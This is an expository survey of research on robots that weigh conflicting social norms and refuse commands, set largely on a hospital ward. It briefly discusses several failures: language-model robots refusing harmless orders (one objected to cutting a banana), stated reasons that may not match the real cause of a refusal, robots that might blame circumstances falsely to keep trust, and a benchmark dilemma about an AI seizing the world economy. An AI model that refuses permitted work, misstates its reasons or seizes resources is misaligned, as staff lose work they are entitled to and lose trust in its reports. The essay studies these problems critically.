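In the first test the robot had only the cleaning norm, which it could not follow perfectly because the person kept making messes and its battery ran down. It occasionally suspended the norm to recharge, because an empty battery would have forced it to suspend the norm forever. The other three tests involved several norms.

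| Situation | Cost of each option | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waited, and cleaned the other room if necessary |
| Broken glass, no way to warn the person | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuumed and damaged itself |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | Interrupt, then leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupted the call |

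The 5,001 is 1 for one step with a dirty floor plus 5,000 for a 12.5% chance that the person walks in and gets hurt (0.125 × 40,000). The 103.96 is about 4 for probably interrupting the call plus 100 for leaving glass on the floor forever.

The last result depends on the discount factor, γ. A violation of weight 1 that never ends adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If γ were 0.995, it would add up to 200, interrupting would come to about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. The discount factor therefore decides whether the glass stays on the floor, although nobody would choose it for that purpose. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable to discount the wrongness of future violations. Doubling or halving any of the weights would not change the other two results, because the weights are so far apart.

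The method also becomes much slower as norms are added, because each norm multiplies the number of states and doubles the number of choices per step. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest first working out which norms are likely to be relevant. The earlier proposal to give each context its own small planning problem would also limit how many norms the robot considers at once, although ten norms per context may already be too many.

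### Inferring the weights from behaviour

The designer has to supply the weights, but few nurses could say whether quiet should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.45. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore tried to infer the weights from what a demonstrator does when norms conflict. The learner starts with the norms, which it might have learned from demonstrations as described earlier. It predicts the demonstrator's choices for a given set of weights by assuming that actions with lower expected violation costs are more likely, then adjusts the weights until its predictions match the observed behaviour as closely as possible.

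They tested this on a grid of three by three cells. The demonstrator, a program that used their own planner, started in the bottom-left corner. One norm was to be in the "good" top-left cell, and another was to stay out of the "bad" cell between the two. Moves succeeded 80% of the time. When the weight on avoiding the bad cell was less than 1.82 times the weight on being in the good one, the best route led straight through the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5 times, it led through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14 times, along the far edge. Above 14 times, the demonstrator no longer went to the good cell. The learner also received two decoy norms, to avoid the good cell and to be in the bad one. It watched ten runs of ten steps for each set of weights.

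| Demonstrator's behaviour | Actual weights (reach good, avoid bad) | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Goes through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.32, 0.67 |
| Goes along the far edge | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.08, 0.90 |
| Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.93 |

In the first three cases, the inferred weights led to exactly the demonstrator's policy but were still wrong. In the first case, the learner inferred that reaching the good cell mattered twice as much as avoiding the bad one, although the two mattered equally. Any ratio below 1.82 would have produced the same route, so the learner could not identify the right one from the demonstrations. Similarly, if a nurse speaks to patients who are awake and enters silently when they are asleep, a robot can infer only that the norm to announce oneself is stronger than the demand for quiet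 around awake patients and weaker than the demand for quiet around sleeping ones.

In the fourth case the learner gave a weight of 0.07 to the decoy norm of avoiding the good cell, and its policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz attribute the errors to a setting of their algorithm, and found that changing it generally improved the results but made the algorithm slower. A deeper difficulty may be that someone who always sacrifices one norm for another behaves much like someone who rejects it. If the nurses on a busy ward never have time to knock, a robot could infer that knocking is wrong.

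Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest letting the learner ask people about invented situations, as they do in their work on learning rules. It could choose dilemmas in which two possible sets of weights lead to different actions, and people's answers would narrow the ranges of the weights.

### Adding costs or ranking norms

The planner adds up the demands of the norms that each option would break, so several weak norms can outweigh a strong one. Suppose a robot is carrying strong pain medication on a bulky cart when a nurse calls it into a crowded room. Leaving the medication unattended in the corridor would break a norm with a demand of 0.9. Taking the cart into the room would interrupt a conversation, make a visitor stand up and block the door for a minute, and each of these breaks a norm with a demand of 0.4. The total for taking the cart is 1.2, so the robot leaves the medication in the corridor.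 Under a strict ranking, the robot would compare the strongest norms first and consider weaker ones only to break a tie, so it would take the cart along. Most people would probably agree with the ranking here.

In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) changed the planner to allow for such cases. Each norm has a priority as well as a weight. The robot never breaks a higher-priority norm to save lower-priority ones, however many there are, but it adds up weights within the same priority. In their example, a robot shops for its owner, and its goal of leaving the shop with an item has a lower priority than the norm against shoplifting. If the robot has enough money, it buys the item. Otherwise, it leaves with nothing, however much the owner wants the item.

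A designer could imitate priorities with weights alone by giving the higher norm a weight greater than all the lower ones combined. But as Kasenberg and colleagues note, the designer would have to know in advance how many lower norms there could be, and a norm such as "do not disturb a patient" applies once for every patient the robot meets. Priorities also keep safety or moral norms visibly distinct from the rest.

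The case for adding up violations is strongest when there are many of them or the risks are small. If one norm has a demand of 0.41 and another 0.40, a strict ranking would have the robot break the weaker one thirty times, for thirty different patients, to avoid breaking the stronger one once. Small risks are an even greater problem for a strict ranking. Suppose the norm against running into people has the top priority, and a trip to Ms. Jones' room carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. The robot would never leave its dock, because the 2020 planner compares the expected satisfaction of the highest priority first. With the weights from the vacuum-cleaning tests, the expected penalty would be only 0.000001 × 40,000 = 0.04, and the robot would go. The shopping example avoids this problem because the result of every action in it is certain.

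A robot can also keep adding, but with penalties that rise more steeply than the demands. If the penalty for a breach is 10^D − 1, where D is the demand, then three breaches of 0.4 total 4.5 and one of 0.9 totals 6.9. The robot would keep the medication with it, though five breaches of 0.4 would total 7.6 and reverse the choice. Some conversion of this kind seems necessary. In the vacuum-cleaning tests, injuring a person weighed 8,000 times as much as interrupting one, whereas demands of 1.0 and 0.1 differ only by a factor of ten. The studies behind the scale of demand show that people agree on the order of words such as "expected" and "required", but not that a norm at 0.8 matters twice as much as one at 0.4, as simple addition assumes.

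The best compromise is probably to use priorities for a few grave norms and weights for the rest, provided the planner ignores tiny risks. But demand is a continuous scale, with no marked point where grave norms begin. Neither version of the planner comes with evidence about how people settle such cases.

The 2020 planner also no longer penalizes longer violations more heavily, and treats a norm as either broken or not. Kasenberg and Scheutz had already conceded in their 2018 paper that how bad it is to break a real moral norm probably does not depend mainly on how long the violation lasts. Betraying a secret, for example, is no less serious if it takes only two seconds. But with an all-or-nothing penalty, a robot that has spoken once in a sleeping patient's room has no further reason to be quiet, unless the designer counts each remark as a separate violation.

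Malle and colleagues expect a robot to know when a violation is acceptable, as when someone lies to save a life. As an added safeguard, they suggest that the robot could have to consult a supervisor before it trades off any norm whose demand is below a threshold such as 0.5. Taken literally, this would make the robot ask before breaking the norm of quiet at 0.4 but not before breaking a norm at 0.9. It would make more sense for the robot to ask about strong norms.

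### Efficiency as a mild norm

When two norms conflict, a robot weighs two quantities of the same kind, but when a norm conflicts with a goal, it may have to weigh politeness against seconds or kilowatt-hours. Malle and colleagues argue that a robot needs a common scale for norms and goals, and that reward is the wrong one. A designer can measure the reward for efficiency directly, and it is stable, since a saved kilowatt-hour is worth about the same tomorrow as today. The value of following a norm is harder to express as a reward because it is often symbolic, people may reassess it in new situations, and it can change unexpectedly over time.

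They therefore propose the reverse, expressing efficiency as a norm. "Be efficient" becomes a mild prescription with a demand of, say, 0.3, and the robot plans to satisfy all the norms as well as possible. At Ms. Jones' door, it would stop to speak because failing to announce itself (0.5) is worse than the delay (0.3). It would learn the balance from the community, so a nurse could correct it with the same words she uses for other norms, such as "It's more important to be quick here". In an emergency, the demand for speed could rise to 0.9, just as the demand for quiet rises when a patient is asleep.

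The proposal runs into difficulty because efficiency is a matter of degree. If any delay counts as a single violation, a ten-second delay gets the same penalty as a ten-minute one. If the robot instead receives a penalty of 0.3 for every extra time step, a two-step announcement adds up to 0.6, and the robot again walks in unannounced. Someone therefore has to decide how much demand to assign to each length of delay, which is the same conversion problem the proposal was meant to solve. The proposal does make the problem easier to put to people, since one can ask nurses how long a delay they would consider "unacceptable".

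Efficiency also probably does not always meet the condition of normative demand. Nurses surely insist that medicine arrive on time, but they probably do not insist that a robot save electricity, which is more likely a wish of whoever pays the bill. If that wish counts as a norm, the robot can no longer distinguish norms from preferences. Malle and colleagues give 0.3 only as an example. A survey could show whether people demand efficiency from robots at all.

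Kasenberg and Scheutz's planners put norms ahead of efficiency. In the original version, the robot first minimises violation costs, then pursues other goals only through the actions that are still allowed. In the 2020 version, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest a small penalty per step at the lowest priority, so that the robot takes the shortest of the plans that satisfy its norms equally well. Such a robot would never be rude to save time, but it might go round the whole hospital to avoid interrupting a chat in the corridor. Treating efficiency as a norm allows a long enough delay to count against a minor courtesy.

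### Written rules and their exceptions

Robots that run on language models can be given norms as ordinary sentences. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of such rules a constitution. The designer puts it at the start of the model's instructions, and the model checks whether a proposed action would violate it. The Google DeepMind team also released the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how well models recognise undesirable actions.

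Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are strictly ranked. A robot must not harm people, must obey them unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. In his story *Runaround*, the robot Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place on Mercury. According to the ranking, it should go, but it runs in circles around the fuel, as though obedience and self-protection had equal weight. It stops only when a human walks into danger and the first law overrides the other two.

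Sermanet and colleagues generate most of their rules from the bottom up. A model takes a photograph of an ordinary scene and proposes a hazardous change, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator makes the change, and the model then writes instructions that would be good or bad in the new scene, and rules against the bad ones. One rule is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Another procedure assembles the constitution, adding a rule only if the others don't already cover it or conflict with it ethically.

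A process called auto-amending then adds exceptions to the rules. A language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, a robot that obeys Asimov's first law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because an incision injures the patient. The amendment replaces the absolute ban on injuring people with the aim of minimising harm.

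Sermanet and colleagues evaluated the constitutions by comparing Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of whether an instruction was undesirable with people's. In a second run, they told the model to reverse its own standard of good and bad but still follow the constitution, which shows how much the rules themselves guide its judgments.

| Rules | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with reversed values |
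|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| The same, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| The same, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The best reported result, 84.3%, is the average of the two percentages in the last row. In normal use, the longest constitution improved agreement by only about four points over no rules, and a two-line constitution called "Good Person", amended once, did slightly better at 88.8%. The model without rules was also at a disadvantage because it answered a somewhat different question.

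Exceptions improved the generated rules but made the Three Laws worse, perhaps because "minimise harm" depends more on how the model interprets harm than "do not injure" does. After ten rounds, exceptions had also lengthened the 128 rules to an average of about 2,300 characters each. Sermanet and colleagues value written rules because people can review and edit them, but hardly any nurse would read a document that long.

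Amending rules one at a time can also leave gaps. For example, one rule might become "announce yourself, unless the patient is asleep" and another "keep quiet, unless the medicine is urgent". When a sleeping patient needs urgent medicine, both exceptions apply, so neither rule stops the robot from shouting. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that rules may conflict and that amended rules tend to drift towards similar general principles. They leave detecting and resolving conflicts to future work.

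The benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle such clashes. Its part on dilemmas accounts for only 188 of the 1,140 human judgments, and the main results combine all the parts into a single score. Some of the dilemmas are also easy. In one, an AI ordered to make as many paper clips as possible must choose between taking over the world economy and using a reasonable amount of resources. In a live demonstration, the model's mistakes were in interpreting single rules. For example, it objected to cutting a banana because its constitution told it to be careful with fragile items.

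Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the *NormAct* trials described earlier suggest that newer models still have difficulty when a norm conflicts with a goal, even when they are given the exact norm.

A written constitution usually has no weights. Some generated rules set a priority, such as putting other people's safety above the robot's own goals, but this doesn't help when two safety rules conflict. The language model then decides which rule to break, and the staff cannot find or change the basis of that decision in the text. With weighted norms, they can at least see that quiet has a demand of 0.7 and announcing 0.5. The robot can also use these numbers to justify what it did. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues had a planning agent give such justifications in ordinary language.

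## Refusing a command and giving the reason

A robot that weighs its norms will sometimes conclude that it should refuse a command. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle asks what a robot nurse should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor is unavailable to approve it. If the patient is Ms. Jones and the robot is the nurse assistant from the earlier examples, the robot should presumably refuse. It also has to give her a reason, and because she is in pain, she will probably act on whatever it says.

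A robot may refuse a command because it is unable to carry it out, because the speaker lacks the authority to give it, or because a norm forbids it. If the lock of the medicine cabinet is jammed, the robot cannot fetch the morphine until someone repairs it. If only a doctor may raise the dose, the robot could fetch the extra morphine, but Ms. Jones has no authority to order it. If the dose could stop her breathing, the robot should refuse even when a doctor asks. Each reason suggests a different next step, so giving the wrong reason misleads the speaker. If the robot blamed the lock when the dose actually lacked a doctor's approval, Ms. Jones might ask a visitor to force the cabinet open.

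### Five conditions for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order has to meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it, now and normally?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this?
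5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate a norm?

Ms. Jones' request meets the first three conditions because the robot delivers medicine every day, the cabinet opens, and nothing more urgent is waiting. It fails the fourth because a patient cannot raise her own dose. It probably fails the fifth too, since the ward surely prohibits handing out morphine that no doctor has approved. In a slightly different situation, the request would fail a different condition first.

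| Situation | Condition that fails | What the robot could say |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has taught the robot to use the cabinet | Knowledge | "I don't know how to open it." |
| The lock is jammed | Capacity | "The lock is jammed." |
| The robot is carrying another patient's urgent dose | Priority and timing | "I can come back in five minutes." |
| Ms. Jones asks, and no doctor has approved | Role | "Only a doctor can raise your dose." |
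| A doctor orders a dangerous dose | Permissibility | "That dose could stop her breathing." |

Briggs and Scheutz programmed the last two conditions into DIARC, the software architecture of their robots, as a rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

An agent adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation unless the goal is reserved for administrators, in which case only an administrator's wish does. On the ward, raising a dose would be a reserved goal and the doctors would be the administrators, so Ms. Jones' wish would create no obligation. Under the program's only norm about permissibility, everyone has permission not to do something that might harm any agent, including the robot.

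In standard deontic logic the two halves of this rule mean the same thing, because being obliged to act means not being permitted to refrain. The rule makes sense only if the first half stands for a provisional duty that comes with a role and that safety can cancel. The safety norm only permits the robot to decline, but the program always does, so it cannot distinguish an order it may refuse from one it must refuse. A robot that might strain its arm by moving a heavy bed could reasonably move it anyway in a fire, but it must refuse an order to give an overdose.

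Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the program on a Nao standing at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, the robot adopted the goal, switched on its sonar, and replied that it could not because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already stored the fact that there was no support, so the safety norm blocked the goal and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, and the robot agreed and walked.

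The robot accepted the promise without questioning it. That does little harm when the worst outcome is a broken Nao, but a patient could just as easily claim that the doctor has already agreed. A robot that accepts exceptions has to check who is entitled to grant them. The demonstration was a proof of concept without measurements, and Briggs and Scheutz planned to test the system properly with users.

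Some bad orders meet all five conditions. Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016) gives the example of a forgetful owner who tells an elder-care robot to wash the "dirty clothes" that have just come out of the washer. The robot knows how to do the task, is able to do it, and has time. The owner has the authority to give the order, and hardly any norm forbids washing clean clothes. But the owner mistakenly believes the clothes are dirty, so the robot should mention that they are clean before it obeys or refuses.

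### Questions that sound like consent

A robot has to understand an order before it can check whether to obey it, but asking what an ambiguous order means can suggest that the robot will obey. Suppose a visitor tells the robot nurse assistant to get him the morphine from the drawer, and the drawer holds two strengths. If the robot asks, "The ten or the twenty milligrams?", the visitor can reasonably conclude that it will hand over one of them, even though it hasn't agreed to.

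In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, computer scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, trace this effect to the design of robots that process language. One component generates a clarifying question as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning has taken place. They say the robot then gives a false impression of its moral dispositions and weakens people's sense of the norm or their readiness to apply it in that situation.

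The second, more serious consequence is that the robot may weaken people's own moral norms, which affects what they do after it has left. Jackson and Williams (2019) argue in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* that robots that speak can influence human morality more than other technologies do, because people naturally see them as moral agents. People can also think less of a robot merely for implying that it is willing to break a norm.

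The robot can avoid the problem by checking every possible reading of the order against its norms before it asks about any of them. If the visitor isn't allowed to have either strength, it should refuse without asking. If he said "the tube from the drawer" and the drawer holds a tube of hand cream and a tube of prescription gel, it should ask only whether he means the hand cream. This takes more computation, because an order with three ambiguous words and four candidates for each has 64 readings. The robot also needs access to its norms while it is still working out what the person means.

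### When an order is both wrong and impossible

The 2015 program checks whether the robot knows how to carry out an order before it checks obligations and norms. If someone orders the robot to do something both forbidden and unfamiliar, it replies that it does not know how. That answer is true, but it suggests that the robot would obey if someone taught it how.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people which reasons a robot should give in such cases. They write that the 2015 program communicates all its reasons, although, as originally described, it stops at the first check that fails. In their videos, a Nao stands between two people, one of them asleep, and the other orders it to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. Throwing the cup is nearly impossible for the robot, while pushing it is only somewhat hard.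 How wrong the order is depends on whether the cup is empty or holds water or hot coffee. Each of the 97 participants saw three of the nine combinations and chose among four refusals for each.

Of the 291 choices, 132 were for a refusal that named only the norm and 126 for one that named both the norm and the robot's inability. Only 13 were for a refusal that named the inability alone, and 20 for a bare "I cannot do that." So 89% of the choices were for a refusal that named the norm. The proportions hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the act, and there was strong statistical evidence that neither affected the choices.

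People who preferred the norm alone often said that the robot's aim was irrelevant. Those who wanted both reasons thought that it was useful to know what the robot can do, or that the person would then stop asking. Two features of the study weaken the evidence against mentioning inability. Participants had already learned what the robot could and could not do, so they did not need the information. And for the easiest act, the robot cited a 10% chance of failing, which is not a reason to refuse and implies that it had considered pouring coffee on someone. The orders were also all clearly wrong, so the study provides little evidence about minor breaches, where inability may be the more natural excuse.

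A sensible policy for the robot nurse assistant would be to check the norms first, name the norm that forbids the act, and mention a limitation only if the person might otherwise rely on an ability the robot lacks.

### From a formula to a sentence

Briggs and Scheutz wrote by hand the code that produces reasons, one case at a time, and wanted a more general mechanism. Norms written in temporal logic can provide one, because the formula that rules out an act also describes what would be wrong with it. The programs Kasenberg and colleagues published in 2019 and 2020, mentioned in the previous section, answer "why" questions by comparing what an agent did with what it would have had to do otherwise.

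For Ms. Jones' request, such a program could start from two norms, with the higher priority on the first:

¬give W approved

G (pain → F help)

W is the weaker "until" described earlier, so the first formula means "do not give the morphine until a doctor approves it, even if none ever does". G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the second formula means that the robot must eventually get help whenever a patient reports pain. Giving her the morphine now would break the first norm, and ignoring her would break the second. Calling the doctor on duty and waiting breaks neither, as long as someone answers, so the planner chooses that option.

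When Ms. Jones asks why the robot won't give her the morphine now, it can work out the answer in four steps:

1. It turns her question into a formula for what she wants instead, here that it gives the morphine before anyone approves.
2. It looks for the best plan that makes this formula true. If there is none, the answer is that the robot cannot do it.
3. It compares the norms that this plan would break with those that its own plan breaks.
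4. It puts the difference into words, and adds what it is doing instead.

The robot could say, "If I gave you more morphine now, I would be giving it before a doctor has approved it. I have called the doctor on duty." A program can build the first sentence from a phrase for each symbol and a connecting word for each operator. The grammar takes some care, because the norm uses "not until" and the sentence about breaking it needs "before". Putting "it is not the case that" in front of every formula would produce correct but nearly unintelligible sentences.

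The robot's reason comes from the same comparison that decided its action, so it cannot be a pretext. It can still be a bad reason if the norms are wrong, and the robot cannot cite a norm that nobody gave it. If its planner ranks norms by priority, the robot can give a complete reason in a few words, such as "Your safety comes before your comfort." If its planner adds up norm violations, the robot may have to list several small ones, and the listener might accept each of them but disagree that together they justify refusing.

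Norms also govern the reasons a robot gives. If a visitor asks the robot why he can't go in, the fullest answer may be that Ms. Jones is having a catheter changed. The ward's privacy norms prohibit that answer, so the program should check its reply as it would any other action, and say only "The nurse is with her."

### Explanations and justifications

A robot can explain an act by saying what led to it, or justify the act by naming the norm that made it right. Suppose the robot has woken Ms. Jones to give her an urgent dose, and she complains. "I spoke because my plan includes an announcement at the door" is a correct explanation, but a robot with terrible norms could truthfully say the same. "I woke you because the dose could not wait, and you should know who is giving it to you" is a justification. She can agree or disagree with it, and either way she learns what the robot considers important.

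Malle and Scheutz (2015) listed justifications, excuses and apologies among the ways people negotiate moral criticism. Malle and Phillips (2023) later tested justifications given by robots in moral dilemmas. According to Hanson and colleagues' summary, a robot that justified its choice by citing a norm kept people's trust and received less blame, but correctly explaining the cause did not have this effect.

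*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants. Justifications reduced people's disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The proposed interpretation is that people blame the robot for the norm it broke while also crediting it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. This matters for robots on a ward because whenever two norms conflict, somebody is likely to think the robot kept the wrong one.

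The same finding is also a reason for caution, because the experiments measured how trustworthy the robot seemed, and a robot that argues well but has poor judgment would presumably seem trustworthy too.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tracked people's trust in a robot over time after it refused to help them. The 38 participants played a firefighting game for about 20 minutes with a robot that helped with the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot refused for 30 seconds to come because it was helping someone else out of the building, which players could not know unless told. Half of the players read only "I'm busy," and the other half read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

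| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Someone else has to get out first | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to soften the initial disappointment, but trust recovered almost completely with it and only partly without it. Webb and colleagues call their longer message an explanation, but in the terms used here it is close to a justification, because it appeals to somebody's greater need, although it does not state the norm. The experiment therefore compares a justification with a curt refusal and cannot show what effect a neutral explanation would have had.

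The questionnaires from before and after the game give less support. The average score fell by 6.4 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.8 with the longer message. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the drops differ by only about half a point, on average scores of around 70. With 19 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the two messages had different effects.

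In a navigation study by Bai and Chen, a robot deviated from its instructions and blamed outside circumstances, its own ability or its own integrity. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best. If designers chose reasons only for their effect on trust, a robot would learn to blame circumstances even when they weren't the cause.

### Matching the force of a refusal to the order

A refusal can give offence even when the reason for it is correct. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* that the phrasing of a refusal matters as well as the decision. Most experiments on this question are based on politeness theory, which starts from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. Face includes the wish for approval and the wish to be free from imposition. An order imposes on the person who receives it. Refusing an order on moral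 grounds threatens the wish for approval of the person who gave the order, because it expresses disapproval of what they wanted.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that this threat should be proportional to the gravity of the order. They showed 58 people videos in which the robot Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper answers with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations and rated how harsh each answer was from 0 to 100, with 50 as the ideal.

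| Request | Pepper's answer | Judgment of its harshness | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | 1.4 |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | 88,850 |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough | 2.7 |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right | 3.0 |

A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than its rival. In this table, the two hypotheses are the judgment in the row and its opposite. Researchers commonly treat factors below 3 as inconclusive, so the table contains only one firm result, that people liked Pepper less when it gave a stern lecture about a small matter. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure should err on the side of mildness.

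The politeness ratings are better evidence that an answer can be too mild. Participants rated the question about the wallet 67 on average, where 50 was again ideal, and the evidence that this was too polite was overwhelming. However, they already found Pepper somewhat too polite, at 60, before anyone had asked it for anything improper. The rebuke is also the only one of the two answers that calls the request wrong, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of moral judgment.

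In this study, unlike in the work on ambiguous orders, the robot's question did not weaken the norm. The robot's answer made no difference to how permissible people found the request. Jackson and colleagues suspect that this is because neither answer implied that the robot was willing to obey. "Are you sure you should be asking me?" does not assume that the robot will do the task, as "Which wallet?" does.

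The advice to be mild is based largely on how much people like the robot, which is a doubtful goal when somebody is trying to rob a colleague. Malle and Scheutz point out that people expect members of a community to censure violations, and that criticism of the wrong intensity may itself break a norm. A further-reaching argument from Confucian ethics, summarised in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, is that a morally competent robot should be willing to rebuke and blame people even when this is impolite, because rebukes help them to reflect and to develop their virtues.

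Later experiments tested more ways of phrasing a refusal. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) ran a study in person with 31 students from an engineering university. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated it online with 200 people. While a teammate is out of the room, someone asks the robot to tamper with the code for her pay, help with cheating, join in bullying her, or play a harmless prank. The robot answers bluntly, formally with an apology, chummily, or so indirectly that the criticism is barely noticeable. People judged the blunt and formal answers more appropriate than the others, and called the indirect ones uncanny or irritating. Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which the robot adjusts the force of its answer to the violation but always speaks directly.

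This fits badly with Jackson's result for the hint, where an indirect question was about right. The two can be reconciled if the robot refuses small requests with a formal sentence that is direct but mild, such as "I'm sorry, the rules don't allow hints". A robot that stores its norms as tuples already has a number it could use to choose the wording. It could apologize when the demand is −0.3 and say a flat "No, that is forbidden" when it is −0.9, taking the words from the graded vocabulary that Malle measured. No experiment has yet linked the two scales, and 188 of the 200 online participants were North American, so people elsewhere may set the levels differently.

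### Appeals to a role

A robot can also refuse a command by appealing to its role. Wen and colleagues compared refusals that cite the norm that obeying would violate with refusals of the form "If I obeyed, I would not be a good teammate". According to Hanson and colleagues, a 2022 study by Wen, Han and Williams found that which kind people prefer depends on the context.

Some refusals may be better explained by a role than by a general moral judgement. Many norms bind only the holder of a role, as with the waiter and the customer, and for these "A nurse may not do that" is more exact than "That is wrong". It is less clear that an appeal to roles influences people when a machine makes it. In an experiment summarised in the National Science Foundation's repository, people could cheat in a dice game after receiving moral advice from a human or a Nao robot. Advice based on Confucian ideas about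 roles reduced cheating when it came from the human, but the robot's advice did not work, whatever ethical theory it drew on. Discouraging cheating is harder than declining an order, so the result is not evidence against role-based refusals themselves, but it does give less reason to hope that robots will improve people's morals by refusing well.

The reason also has to be plausible coming from a robot. In a 2026 study that Vonasch co-wrote, a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars, and explained the odd offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot though not from a human, and they trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. A robot nurse assistant that refuses because it "would feel terrible" might lose trust in the same way, while "I am not allowed to give out medicine without approval" is plausible from a robot or a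 human.

### Robots that run on language models

In all of these experiments, researchers decided in advance what the robot would refuse and wrote its lines. A robot on a ward has to decide for itself, and it will sometimes refuse proper orders. Suppose it receives 200 orders a day, one of them improper, and that it catches 95% of improper orders but wrongly refuses 2% of proper ones. It would refuse about four proper orders and one improper order a day, so only about a fifth of its refusals would be justified. The nurses would soon stop listening to its reasons. Because improper orders are rare, the rate at which the robot refuses proper orders matters more to daily life on the ward than the share of improper orders it catches.

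Language models are prone to refusing orders needlessly. One objected to cutting a banana, and some in the *NormAct* trials gave up a goal to follow a norm when they could have satisfied both. A planner with explicit norms can be overcautious too, but it makes the same mistake every time, and an engineer can find the formula responsible. A language model may accept an order in one wording and refuse it in another, so a test should include several wordings of each order, as well as harmless orders that resemble forbidden ones.

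The reason a model gives may not be the one that determined its action. When a robot refuses a command, one can test its stated reason by removing the obstacle it named. If the robot says it can't bring the morphine because no doctor has approved it, but still refuses after a doctor approves it, the missing approval was at most part of the reason. The Nao at the edge of the table would have passed this test, since it walked as soon as somebody promised to catch it.

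A designer can also have a planner decide whether to refuse and identify the norm the command would break, while the language model only puts the result into a sentence that suits the listener. The nurse then hears fluent speech and can still look up the norm behind it. This approach fails if the model softens "not until a doctor has approved it" to "not right now" for a patient in pain.

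## Whose norms the robot learns

A nurse who looks up the norm behind a robot's refusal may find a rule that nobody on her ward would endorse. In the formula from the first section, S stands for the community that holds the norm, and the numbers for demand and prevalence mean little unless that community is specified. Researchers have mostly collected such numbers from people paid small amounts to answer online surveys. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) complain that nearly all research on moral judgments of robots relies on narrow groups of participants, most of them Western and English-speaking.

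### One number for a divided ward

Suppose designers ask 100 staff and patients on a ward whether the robot should wake patients at six to give them their medicine, and 80 say yes. The consensus score is 80% whether staff and patients each split four to one in favour, or all 80 staff said yes and all 20 patients said no. The averaging algorithm from 2017 would also compute much the same uncertainty interval in both cases, although in the second case every patient the robot wakes objects.

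A smaller minority is even easier to miss. If only five of the 100 are patients and all five object, the score is still 95%, as high as the most obvious prescriptions scored in the detection experiment. Data cleaning can remove such a minority altogether. The rule used to exclude participants who seemed confused in that experiment could, on a ward, also exclude a patient who disagrees with most of what the staff take for granted.

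Designers can avoid this by recording each person's role along with their answer. They still have to decide which group the robot should follow. Staff know more about hygiene, but patients are better judges of how they want to be woken. The definition of a norm refers only to a "relevant" community and gives no way to decide who belongs to it.

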